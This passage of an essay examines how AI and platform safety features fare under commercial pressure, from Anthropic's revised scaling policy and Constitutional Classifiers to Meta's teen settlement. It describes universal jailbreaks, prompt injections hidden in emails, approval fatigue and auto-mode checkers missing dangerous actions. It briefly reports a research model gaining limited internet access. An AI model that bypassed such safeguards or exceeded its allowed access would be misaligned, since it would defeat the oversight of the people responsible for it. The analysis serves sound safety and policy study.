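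Rivals offered longer conversations, which gave Microsoft a reason to loosen its limits on conversation length, but raising them gradually was also a sensible way to test a fix. Microsoft was changing the chatbot at the same time, so the version that allowed 30 turns in June may have been safer than the one that misbehaved in February. Outsiders can't tell whether it was, because Microsoft did not publish how often the chatbot misbehaved at each limit.

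### Safety commitments that depend on rivals

A company can try to protect a safety measure from competitive pressure by committing to it in writing in advance. Anthropic did so in 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains.

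Anthropic (2026) removed that commitment in version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

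Anthropic also argues in the new policy that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. This goes further than the two-company game, where a company that acts alone hurts only itself. The argument is reasonable if a pause would not slow anyone else and Anthropic's research does a lot to make other companies' models safer. But every developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none of them will pause.

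Critics also objected that Anthropic had changed the terms. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter wrote that the old policy had clearly read as unconditional, and that Anthropic could have said so if it had meant to pause only when others made equivalent commitments. The old policy did, however, contain an exception from October 2024. It allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer was reaching the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. That exception covered a specific situation, whereas version 3.0 dropped the general promise.

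Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Time he worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually and never reach a point that set off an alarm.

Anthropic replaced the pause with recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and provisions for external review. The contents page of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also lists an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". According to Time, Anthropic promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The second promise therefore applies when Anthropic could most easily slow down without falling behind. It also depends on Anthropic's own view of its position, and several developers could each believe that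 another was ahead.

Other companies had already made their commitments conditional. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 said that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, then announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 said only that the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Some terms of Meta's 2026 settlement with the states also depend on what its rivals do.

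The case for such clauses is that some safeguards achieve little if only one company has them. If people can download a model that helps them make a weapon, the same restriction on a paid model may mostly inconvenience legitimate researchers. But one careless release can lead several companies to loosen their safeguards in turn. Suppose four developers each require safeguards that block 99% of dangerous requests, and a fifth releases a comparable model that blocks 50%. Under a rule like OpenAI's, each of the four could drop to 90% and still be more protective than the fifth. If all four did so, their models would answer ten times as many dangerous requests. OpenAI's check on overall risk is meant to prevent this, but the company that wants to loosen its safeguards carries out the check itself.

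## Running costs, interruptions and changes made by later developers

Even a company with no competitors would have to pay to run its safeguards. A filter that does well in a paper may be unusable in a product because it needs too much computing power, slows down answers, blocks too many ordinary requests or interrupts people too often. A safeguard without these problems can still disappear later, when another developer changes the model.

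### False alarms at a million requests a day

Suppose a chat assistant receives a million requests a day, and one in 10,000 is harmful. That makes 100 harmful requests and 999,900 legitimate ones. If *h* is the harmful share, *c* is the share of harmful requests that a classifier catches and *f* is its false-alarm rate, the number of legitimate requests it blocks for each harmful one it catches is

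*f*(1 − *h*) / (*ch*)

| Classifier that catches 90% of harmful requests | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught per day | 90 | 90 |
| Legitimate requests blocked per day | 9,999 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate requests blocked per harmful one caught | 111 | 11 |

A laboratory test can easily hide this problem. If researchers try the 1% classifier on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, it flags 900 of the harmful ones and 10 of the harmless ones, so 99% of its alarms are correct. In the product, fewer than 1% are correct, only because harmful requests are much rarer. To block no more legitimate requests than harmful ones, the classifier would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 11,000.

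Blocking 111 people to stop one might be worthwhile if that person wants to make a nerve agent, but not if they want a rude joke.

Safety filters can also delay answers. Chat assistants show an answer while they are still writing it. If a filter has to check the whole answer first, the user looks at an empty screen until the answer is finished, which might take 20 seconds. A filter that checks the text as it is written avoids the wait, but it has to judge unfinished sentences, and a single false alarm cuts the answer off.

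### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic had to solve these problems for its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen what users ask Claude and what Claude writes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how the researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden topics, had a language model generate examples of both, and trained the filters on them. The aim was to stop universal jailbreaks, ways of wording requests that get a model to answer most of the forbidden questions in a field.

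Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype defence against jailbreaks. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for one without success. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat site, and the post acknowledges that such a system "might not be practical to deploy".

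The researchers then lengthened the list of permitted topics, adjusted the thresholds and built the filters from a smaller model.

| Version | Forbidden topics | Share of traffic refused | Refusals per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 44% | 440,000 |
| Improved version | The same | 1.74% | 17,400 |
| Narrower version | Chemical weapons | 0.38% more than without filters | 3,800 more |
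| 2026 version | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 0.05% | 500 |

The fall from 44% to 0.38% exaggerates the improvement, because the second figure is for a filter that covers only one kind of weapon. That figure also comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents only 19 of them. The narrower filter blocked 95% of a large set of computer-generated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for Claude alone, and added 23.7% to computing costs.

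In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a version of its filters that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded for five days, but then four participants got answers to all eight forbidden questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader showed the attackers immediately whether an answer counted, which made their task easier than a real criminal's, so the result doesn't prove that Anthropic had weakened the filters by making them cheaper to run.

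In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first built a new classifier that read each answer together with the question, which made it better at spotting a recipe that called its chemicals "food flavorings". Testers found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt, but the system needed 50% more computation.

The researchers then used two filters. The first needs little computation and screens every exchange, passing suspicious ones to a second filter that needs more. The first filter can raise many false alarms without annoying anyone because it doesn't refuse anything itself. In the final version, it is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of numbers the model has already produced internally while writing the answer. For one of Google's open models, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token,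 while a small separate classifier needs 8 billion. The probe also averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so one odd word is less likely to end an answer.

Anthropic tested the finished system for a month in a shadow deployment, which normally means recording a system's decisions on real traffic without acting on them. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second filter, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at roughly 1%. For a company that spends $500 million a year running its assistant, the annual cost of the filters would fall from about $119 million to $5 million.

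Anthropic's post also describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured the previous generation at 0.073% on production traffic, so the drop from that generation is about a third. The reduction in computing is much larger, and it did not weaken security. In 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness, the lowest rate of the four systems in the paper.

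Anthropic had a strong reason to keep trying to reduce the cost, because its Responsible Scaling Policy required adequate safeguards before it released more capable models. If no launch had depended on the filter, the 44% prototype might never have been developed beyond the research stage.

A company may also accept more false alarms in order to launch a product. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with deliberately cautious safeguards, knowing that they would catch many harmless requests and frustrate users. Starting with a very broad biology filter let the company release the model while it was still refining the filter, and Anthropic said the alternative was to hold the model back. The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and a less capable model then answered instead. This makes a false alarm less disruptive because the user still gets an answer.

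### What 21 agent products use

An agent can do damage by deleting files or sending data to the wrong place, sometimes because an attacker has hidden an instruction in a web page or file, which is called a prompt injection. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) compared the protections researchers propose with those companies ship. They examined 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plugins as of April 2026, and sorted the protections into five kinds.

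| Protection | How it works | Papers | Products, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on scope | Someone sets which folders, sites or tools the agent may use | 4 | 16 |
| Approval prompts | The agent asks the user before it acts | 5 | 15 |
| Written rules | Someone writes down what the agent may and may not do | 13 | 14 |
| Trust labels | Data carries a label, such as "untrusted", that limits its use | 8 | 0 |
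| Intent checks | Software compares each action with what the user asked for | 5 | 0 |

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize an email that contains a hidden instruction to forward her passwords. A system with trust labels would mark the email as untrusted and not let its text decide where the agent sends data. An intent check would block the forwarding because it has nothing to do with a summary.

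The abstract describes these two undeployed kinds as the most heavily studied, but written rules account for as many papers as both combined. Researchers mostly proposed precise written rules that a separate program enforces. Five of the 14 production systems of rules instead relied on the agent's own model to follow plain-language instructions, which a prompt injection can override. A count of products that have written rules therefore overstates how widely the research is used.

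Wang and colleagues conclude that companies have learned from experience to rely on people. Some of the reasons for doing so are good. A request such as "fix this bug" leaves out most of what the user would and would not allow, and even a perfect model can't recover information nobody gave it. An attacker who can trick an agent may also be able to trick the model that checks it.

The adoption figures are weak support for this conclusion. An approval prompt is easy to build, and it makes the user partly responsible for whatever happens next. Companies also copy each other, so 15 products with prompts don't amount to 15 independent findings that prompts work. RTBAS, a research system that asks for approval only when an action looks risky, stopped every targeted attack in its tests and reduced the agent's usefulness by only 2%. No product in the survey had adopted it, though at least one might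 have if companies simply shipped whatever worked best.

Running costs may explain part of the gap. For example, an intent check called MELON runs the agent again with the user's request masked and compares the two runs, which could nearly double the computing bill. Wang and colleagues looked mainly at users' effort, but found that it could not explain the lack of intent checks, since these require no effort from the user. They suggest, though nobody has tested either idea, that companies find an invisible protection hard to sell and that an unexplained refusal annoys people more than a prompt does.

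### Approval fatigue

Approval prompts protect people only if they read them. A programmer who spends 15 seconds on each of 100 prompts a day loses 25 minutes, almost all of it on harmless actions. Many people eventually click "approve" without reading, a habit known as approval fatigue.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. But they reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they pay more attention to a plan than to one command among dozens.

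Many users also reduce the number of approval prompts themselves. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all approvals. In most products, users can also click "always allow", and each click permanently widens what the agent may do. Wang and colleagues found only two products that offered a way to narrow it again.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published the result to support a change to its own product. The testers also had less to lose in the artificial environment than on their own projects. However, low stakes can't easily explain why the share who refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5%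 after 50 or more prompts, since the stakes didn't change.

### Automatic approval

The study counted no products with intent checks among its 21, but that count was arguably out of date by April 2026. Claude Code is one of the 21, and on 24 March Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a mode in which a model decides whether each action may go ahead.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the checking model sees only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker could hide instructions. The checker then treats anything the user did not ask for as unauthorised. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work on the code) does not authorise a mass deletion.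 This closely matches Wang and colleagues' definition of an intent check, which judges the agent's actions against the user's ordinary request.

The claim that no product trusts a language model alone to judge an action is now hard to maintain. It had more support earlier, because Claude Code's auto mode was still a research preview on a single subscription plan and combined its intent check with fixed rules about dangerous actions. But on 14 August Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, and OpenAI's rival agent, Codex, has a mode called Auto-review. Claude Code still goes back to asking the user, though, after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Trust labels have made less progress. Auto mode has rules about where confidential data may go, but it does not attach a label that follows the data from step to step.

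Anthropic's marketing of auto mode also suggests why intent checks took so long to reach products. The company sells it as a way to avoid interruptions and says that business customers who adopted it submit about 25% more code changes for review. An intent check that only added refusals would have been harder to sell.

Reducing the interruptions meant missing more dangerous actions. Auto mode's fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage, which reconsiders whatever the first has flagged, cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. The 17% is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic warns that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who already reviews every action carefully.

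If an agent takes 200 actions that need checking and the errors are independent, even a 0.4% false-alarm rate gives a 55% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰). At a 1% rate, the chance is 87%. Anthropic makes false alarms less disruptive by telling the agent why the checker blocked it and letting it try a safer route. To limit delay, Anthropic lets edits to files inside the user's project skip the check, because the user can review them later. The checker also uses extra tokens, which Anthropic charged for until August, when it made auto mode the default.

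### Protections lost when another developer changes the model

In August 2026, auto mode was still opt-in for people who used Claude Code through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI's text watermark is similarly opt-in for businesses that build on its models. In these cases, the original developer still runs the model or can offer the protection as a setting. A developer has much less control once other people have a copy of the model.

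Stable Diffusion, an image generator released for anyone to download in August 2022, included a safety filter in its original code. The filter compared each finished picture with a list of sexual concepts and replaced any match with a placeholder. The image model worked just as well without the filter, so anyone could skip it by changing a few lines of code, and some programs that repackaged the model left it out. Their developers could have had legitimate reasons, since the filter also blocked harmless pictures and used extra computing.

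A protection that developers have trained into the model is harder to leave out, but it can fade when somebody changes the model. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, can weaken safeguards even if nobody intends it to. For example, if a firm fine-tunes a chat model on 5,000 correct answers about tax law, it may get better tax answers but a less cautious model, because none of the examples rewards the model for refusing a dangerous request or admitting that it doesn't know.

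Compression can cause similar losses. Developers compress a model to make it cheaper to run, for instance by storing its internal numbers less precisely. They will probably check that the smaller model is still fast and accurate, but will notice a change in which requests it refuses only if they test that too.

Anthropic's cheap probe reads the internal numbers of one model. If a developer used the same method on an open model, anyone who later fine-tuned that model might have to retrain the probe. A separate classifier that reads only the text would be less sensitive to such changes, but it would cost more to run and would not come with the model unless somebody included it.

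The original developer can't test versions it never sees, and the next developer may not know which protections to look for. Publishing the safety tests with the model would help, because later developers could repeat them after every change. They would still have to pay for any repairs, and their customers might never have known the protection existed.

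## Safety features that stayed in products or were restored by law

Alignment researchers developed RLHF as a prototype, and within a few years most developers of chat assistants had adopted it, although later fine-tuning can weaken its effects. Some other protections have lasted, and a few came back after companies had rejected them.

### How RLHF became standard

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They were concerned that people often can't specify exactly what they want from an AI system, and that a system trained on a badly specified goal may do something its designers never intended. They showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which behaviour looked better, instead of writing a goal themselves. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than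 an hour of a person's time.

OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). Long Ouyang and colleagues described the result, InstructGPT, in a 2022 paper. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with only 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, and they preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should have come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

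The extra training for the largest InstructGPT model used less than 2% as much computing as GPT-3's pretraining. The model did worse on several standard tests, a loss called an alignment tax, but the researchers recovered most of it by mixing some ordinary pretraining text into the later stage. OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for its business customers in January 2022. A company with no interest in safety would have had good reason to do the same, because customers wanted a model that followed instructions.

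Companies took up the parts of the programme that improved their products. Christiano and colleagues had found that training the reward model only once was risky. In the video game Pong, an agent trained that way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. They therefore kept collecting new comparisons during training. InstructGPT relied mostly on comparisons collected before its reinforcement learning began, but Anthropic and Meta later collected fresh ones about once a week because this also improved their assistants.

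The more ambitious part of the programme mostly stayed in research. Human feedback works only if people can tell a good answer from a bad one, and Christiano and others wanted methods that would still work when a model's output was too hard for people to judge. In 2018 they proposed having two models debate before a human judge, and breaking hard questions into pieces that people could check. Christiano wrote in 2023 that he had seen RLHF partly as a basic solution that researchers needed before they could work productively on harder problems. Companies had less commercial reason to develop these methods, because raters could already judge most of what early customers asked for.

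### How Community Notes chooses a note

Community Notes lets volunteers on X write notes that add context to misleading posts. Twitter, as X was then called, began testing it in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers rate each other's notes, and a note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The software predicts each rating as

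baseline + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The baseline is the same for every rating. The rater term is higher for people who rate generously, and the note term is higher for notes that people like regardless of their viewpoint. The viewpoint match raises the prediction when the rater and the note lean the same way and lowers it when they lean in opposite directions. The software finds the values that best fit all the ratings, without any information about people's politics, so people who tend to like the same notes get similar viewpoint values.

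Suppose the baseline is 0.3, every rater term is 0, and each rater has a viewpoint of +1 or −1. One note explains that a flood photo is from another country, and another disputes a senator's claim about taxes.

| Invented ratings | Flood photo | Tax claim |
|---|---|---|
| Number of raters at +1 and −1 | 50 and 50 | 90 and 10 |
| Average rating from the +1 group | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Average rating from the −1 group | 0.70 | 0.10 |
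| Average of all ratings | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Note term | 0.45 | 0.25 |

A simple average would favour the tax note because so many of its supporters rated it. The model attributes most of their high ratings to viewpoint. In the version that Twitter's researchers published in 2022, a note generally needed a note term of at least 0.40 to appear, so only the flood note would appear. The real software also penalises large values, more heavily for the note term than for the viewpoints, which makes it even harder for a one-sided note to pass.

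Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and soon dismissed much of its staff, including many who worked on safety. He kept Birdwatch, renamed it Community Notes and expanded it worldwide. The feature suited him because volunteers do the work for free, notes add information without removing posts, and the published code helps X answer accusations of political bias. Its survival still depends on the owner's support. In February 2025 Musk complained that governments and traditional media were gaming the feature and said he would fix it.

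Meta announced in January 2025 that it would adopt a similar system in the United States and end its fact-checking programme there. The new system initially used X's published algorithm. In 2020, Meta's Guy Rosen had cited the company's fact-checking partners as evidence that it took misinformation seriously. Meta demoted posts that those partners rated false, but a post with a note keeps its reach, so the new safety feature limits circulation less directly than the one it replaced.

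Few notes reach the public. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found that more than 90% of the roughly 1.7 million notes written on X up to March 2025 had never appeared. Rosen reported in September 2025 that Meta had published 6% of the first 15,000 notes on its platforms. Many proposed notes are probably wrong or unnecessary, but the requirement for agreement also holds back accurate ones. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found 283 misleading posts about the 2024 American election for which volunteers had written accurate notes. In 74% of cases, X was not showing those notes to all users.

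The notes that do appear often come too late. In a 2025 *PNAS* paper, Isaac Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by 46% after X attached a note, but by only 12% over a post's whole life. The gap suggests that roughly three-quarters of the reposting happened before the note appeared. X could show notes sooner by requiring fewer ratings, but it would make more mistakes and organised groups could manipulate the system more easily.

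### Meta's settlement with the states

Lawsuits brought back the teenage defaults that Meta had rejected for years. Section 230, a federal law, protects platforms from liability for users' posts. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that the law did not automatically protect platforms from claims about their own designs, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026). In August a federal jury in Oakland began hearing the states' case against Meta, and the company settled within days without admitting liability.

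On 26 August, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered the agreement as a consent judgment, a settlement that a court can enforce, according to Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026). The agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication for advertisers, examined the terms and exhibits.

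| Term | Rule for users aged 13 to 17 | Limits of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across Instagram and Facebook combined | Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count |
| Overnight block | No access from midnight to 6am | Messaging stays open |
| Like counts | Hidden on their own posts and everyone else's | A supervising parent can restore them |
| Feed | The choice of a chronological feed from accounts they follow | The personalised feed stays unless they switch |
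| Pauses | Interruptions after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day, and a notice after 15 minutes without a break | Meta can redesign them |

A supervising parent can also loosen the time limit and the overnight block, but a teenager alone cannot. Teenagers get hidden like counts by default, a setting Meta had declined to adopt after Project Daisy. The pauses resemble Take a Break but are stronger. They must become longer or more prominent as use continues, and Meta must give an independent auditor data on their performance. Meta must offer new teenage users the chronological feed within 10 days of identifying their accounts and then every 90 days, with neither answer preselected. More teenagers will probably choose it that way than if they had to find it in a menu.

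It is too early to say whether Meta is complying. The judgment took effect on 27 August, but the pauses and the feed option are not due until late December. The time limit, overnight block and hidden likes are due by late February 2027, and the age-checking system by August. There are no audit findings yet. The parties had until 26 October to choose the auditor, whose first public summary was due more than a year after the settlement began.

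The public will see only part of what the auditor finds. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, pointed out that the states apparently have to keep the full reports confidential (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). Meta must draw up a plan to correct any material weakness, but it doesn't have to follow the auditor's other recommendations. Private individuals can't sue over a breach of the agreement, although their lawsuits over past harm can continue (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*).

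The judgment also bars misleading statements about how well teen safety features work. This could affect claims like the one Adam Mosseri made about Take a Break in 2021. But the auditor doesn't check such statements, and a state can enforce this term only if most of a six-member committee of attorneys general agree.

Meta will pay between $12.2 billion and $17.2 billion, mostly over ten years. The guaranteed annual instalments are about $1.2 billion, roughly half a percent of Meta's annual advertising revenue at its second-quarter 2026 rate. Payments of that size might not change the design by themselves. The day before the settlement was announced, the states showed an Instagram design director a 2023 slide deck on regulation that he had co-written, which included the line "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." He told the court he did not remember writing it. A judge can order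 Meta to obey the design terms, so the company can't just pay instead of complying.

### The terms that depend on rivals

If Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept equivalent limits and outside audits, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour per app and two hours in total across its apps. The overnight block then runs from 10pm to 7am, and Meta's commitment to these limits extends from five years to ten. About $5 billion of the payments also depends on all three companies adopting these terms and on the richest rivals taking on financial obligations.

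Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) says teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another". This concern is reasonable, and the clause rewarding states that bring in Meta's rivals partly solves the coordination problem between companies. It also helps Meta, which would prefer its competitors to have the same restrictions. Platformer accused the company of presenting a prisoner's dilemma as moral leadership.

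Data on teenagers' phone use supports Meta's argument. Spangler (2026), in *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta*, reported that Lauren Hale of Stony Brook University and co-authors applied the settlement's rules to past app use recorded in a large federally funded study. Meta's two apps made up 19.7% of the time participants spent on five major platforms.

| Rule applied to past use | Meta's apps only | All five platforms |
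|---|---|---|
| Participants who would reach the two-hour limit | 7.7% | 63.1% |
| Use prevented per teenager on heavy-use days | 58 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Use prevented per teenager on very late nights | 10 minutes | 37 minutes |

Hale calls these figures an outer limit. The researchers did not observe what teenagers do when an app locks them out, and some would move to a game or a messaging service. The 63.1% figure also seems to assume one two-hour limit across all five platforms, but under the settlement each company would count only time on its own apps. A teenager could spend 110 minutes a day on each of Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, five and a half hours in total, without reaching a two-hour limit on any of them. With a one-hour limit on each, the total would be three hours.

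The clause can also weaken Meta's terms. If a state settles with a rival on easier terms for age checks, time limits or accountability, it must offer Meta terms that are at least as favourable. TikTok settled with Alabama in September, and Keller (2026) calls its product commitments "pretty weak compared to Meta's" in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*. Alabama will receive $116.2 million up front and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle with TikTok. A state therefore has financial reasons both to hold out for Meta's terms and to help spread TikTok's weaker ones.

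### Objections to the settlement

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, called the settlement a bad deal for all users. EFF (2026) objects that Meta must estimate the age of every user in the participating states, including adults, and treat new users who refuse as teenagers. The agreement limits how often Meta may mistake a teenager for an adult. For age checks bought from outside firms, the limit is 3% for those aged 13 to 15 and 10% for those aged 16 and 17. The agreement does not limit how often Meta may mistake an adult for a teenager. If a system misclassified 2% of 100 million adults as teenagers, two million people would lose access at midnight until they won an appeal.

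Those limits would still greatly improve the protections, since Meta had estimated internally that 30% to 40% or more of teenagers were registered as adults. But EFF is concerned that the company has to watch people more closely to meet the limits. It must look for duplicate accounts, monitor adult accounts for signs that the user is young, and keep data for the auditor. The states have not promised to avoid using that data in other investigations.

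EFF also worries about teenagers who lack a safe relationship with their parents, because a teenager who wants looser limits has to accept supervision that shows a parent who they are messaging. The states can now enforce the rules Meta already has on unsuitable content, so disagreements over those rules could lead to legal action. EFF fears that an attorney general could press the company to hide posts about sexual health or abortion medication.

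EFF would rather give users of all ages tools to set their own limits. This respects their choices and avoids age checks, but the record of optional tools such as Take a Break is strong evidence that it would not protect most teenagers. EFF's privacy objection is stronger, because a default for everyone would need no age checks, though it would also restrict adults.

Daphne Keller, who studies platform regulation, argues that American courts might strike down some of these rules as unconstitutional limits on speech if a legislature passed them, but that users have little chance to challenge them when they are part of a private settlement.

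Others think the settlement demands too little. Former Meta engineer Arturo Béjar objected that it "allows Meta to define harm" (Ortutay and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Time limits and a midnight cutoff*). He compared the time limit to letting a child have two hours of cigarettes a day. The settlement also leaves infinite scroll in place. Gonzalez Rogers asked what would happen to teenagers whose parents could not or would not supervise them, but decided not to prolong the case "for a tweak".

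### European rules on feeds and addictive design

The European Union has dealt with infinite scroll more directly. In July 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings that the design of Instagram and Facebook, including infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations, broke the Digital Services Act, according to PPC Land. It had reached a similar preliminary view of TikTok in February. The companies can reply or offer changes before any final decision. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. For Meta, this would be about $14 billion at its second-quarter rate of advertising revenue, more than the guaranteed payments to the American states over ten years.

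The same law requires very large platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to offer a version of each recommender system that is not based on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to predict what someone will like or do. The rule has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023. It restores some of the choice that GroupLens was designed to give its users, but people have to opt in to the version without profiling.

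Meta gave Instagram and Facebook users the option of a feed that was not personalised. In October 2025, in a case brought by the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, a court in Amsterdam found that the apps returned to the personalised feed when users moved to another section or reopened the app. The court ordered Meta to make the choice permanent and easy to find, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. Unless somebody checks the details, a company can evidently comply with a rule about options in a way that benefits few people.

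A feed without profiling is not always safer. Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, gave some American users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but they saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. The drop in time spent helps explain why a company would not choose to make such a feed the default. The mixed results also give regulators a reason to test a replacement before they require it.

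### OpenAI's safety cases

A company can also build safety checks into its own release process. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Under new rules it described that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI now prepares safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release to customers.

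Suppose OpenAI wants its programmers to use a new agent. It might argue in a safety case that the agent can't reach confidential files, or that monitoring would catch it if it tried. Reviewers would look for evidence for each claim, such as the results of attempts to break into the files. If the agent later goes on sale, the safety case has to change, because customers will give the agent other tools and OpenAI won't control their computers. The review before staff use matters because an agent can do damage inside a company long before it becomes a product.

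A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to release a model. They have to show that it won't cause unacceptable harm, so a safeguard that their argument depends on is part of the product from the start. In the more usual A/B test, the advocates of a safety feature have to show that it won't reduce visits too much.

OpenAI writes the safety case and also decides whether it is good enough, just as it judged the sycophantic GPT-4o update fit to release. A review will protect users only if the reviewers can delay a launch when a rival is about to release its own model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act adds some outside pressure by requiring large developers to publish and follow their safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That penalty is small for OpenAI, which can also rewrite its framework.

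### Four conditions for survival

The cases differ in whether the feature helps the business, what it costs to run, whether people get it by default, and whether anyone outside the company can enforce it.

| Feature | Commercial benefit | Running cost | On by default | Outside enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Large | Low | Yes | Not needed for adoption |
| Community Notes | Some, mainly for reputation | Low, since volunteers do the work | Yes, but on few posts | Little |
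| Meta's time limits and hidden likes | Negative, through lost use | Low, apart from age checks | Yes, for recognised teenagers | Strong |
| European feed without profiling | Negative, through lost use | Low | No | Strong, but slow |
| OpenAI's release reviews | Indirect, through fewer incidents | Staff time and delays | Yes, for every model | Weak |

Commercial benefit or outside enforcement alone can keep a safety feature in a product. RLHF stayed because of its commercial benefit, without a regulator requiring it, while hidden like counts for teenagers became the default only when the states forced the change. Google's SynthID-Text is a partial exception, because it reached users before any law required it and did little for sales.

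A low running cost helps a safety feature stay in a product but isn't enough. Hiding like counts costs almost nothing, yet Meta left them visible by default after Project Daisy, its test of hiding them, reduced revenue. A high running cost is sometimes easier to overcome than lost revenue because engineers can work to reduce it. Anthropic made its Constitutional Classifiers much cheaper to run after making adequate safeguards a condition of release.

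A protective default may be harder to keep than an opt-in tool, which survives easily because it hardly affects the business. Community Notes has a similar advantage because the notes' effect is limited. If notes appeared within minutes on most misleading posts, they would do far more good but also anger more of the platform's most active users, and its owner might support the notes less.

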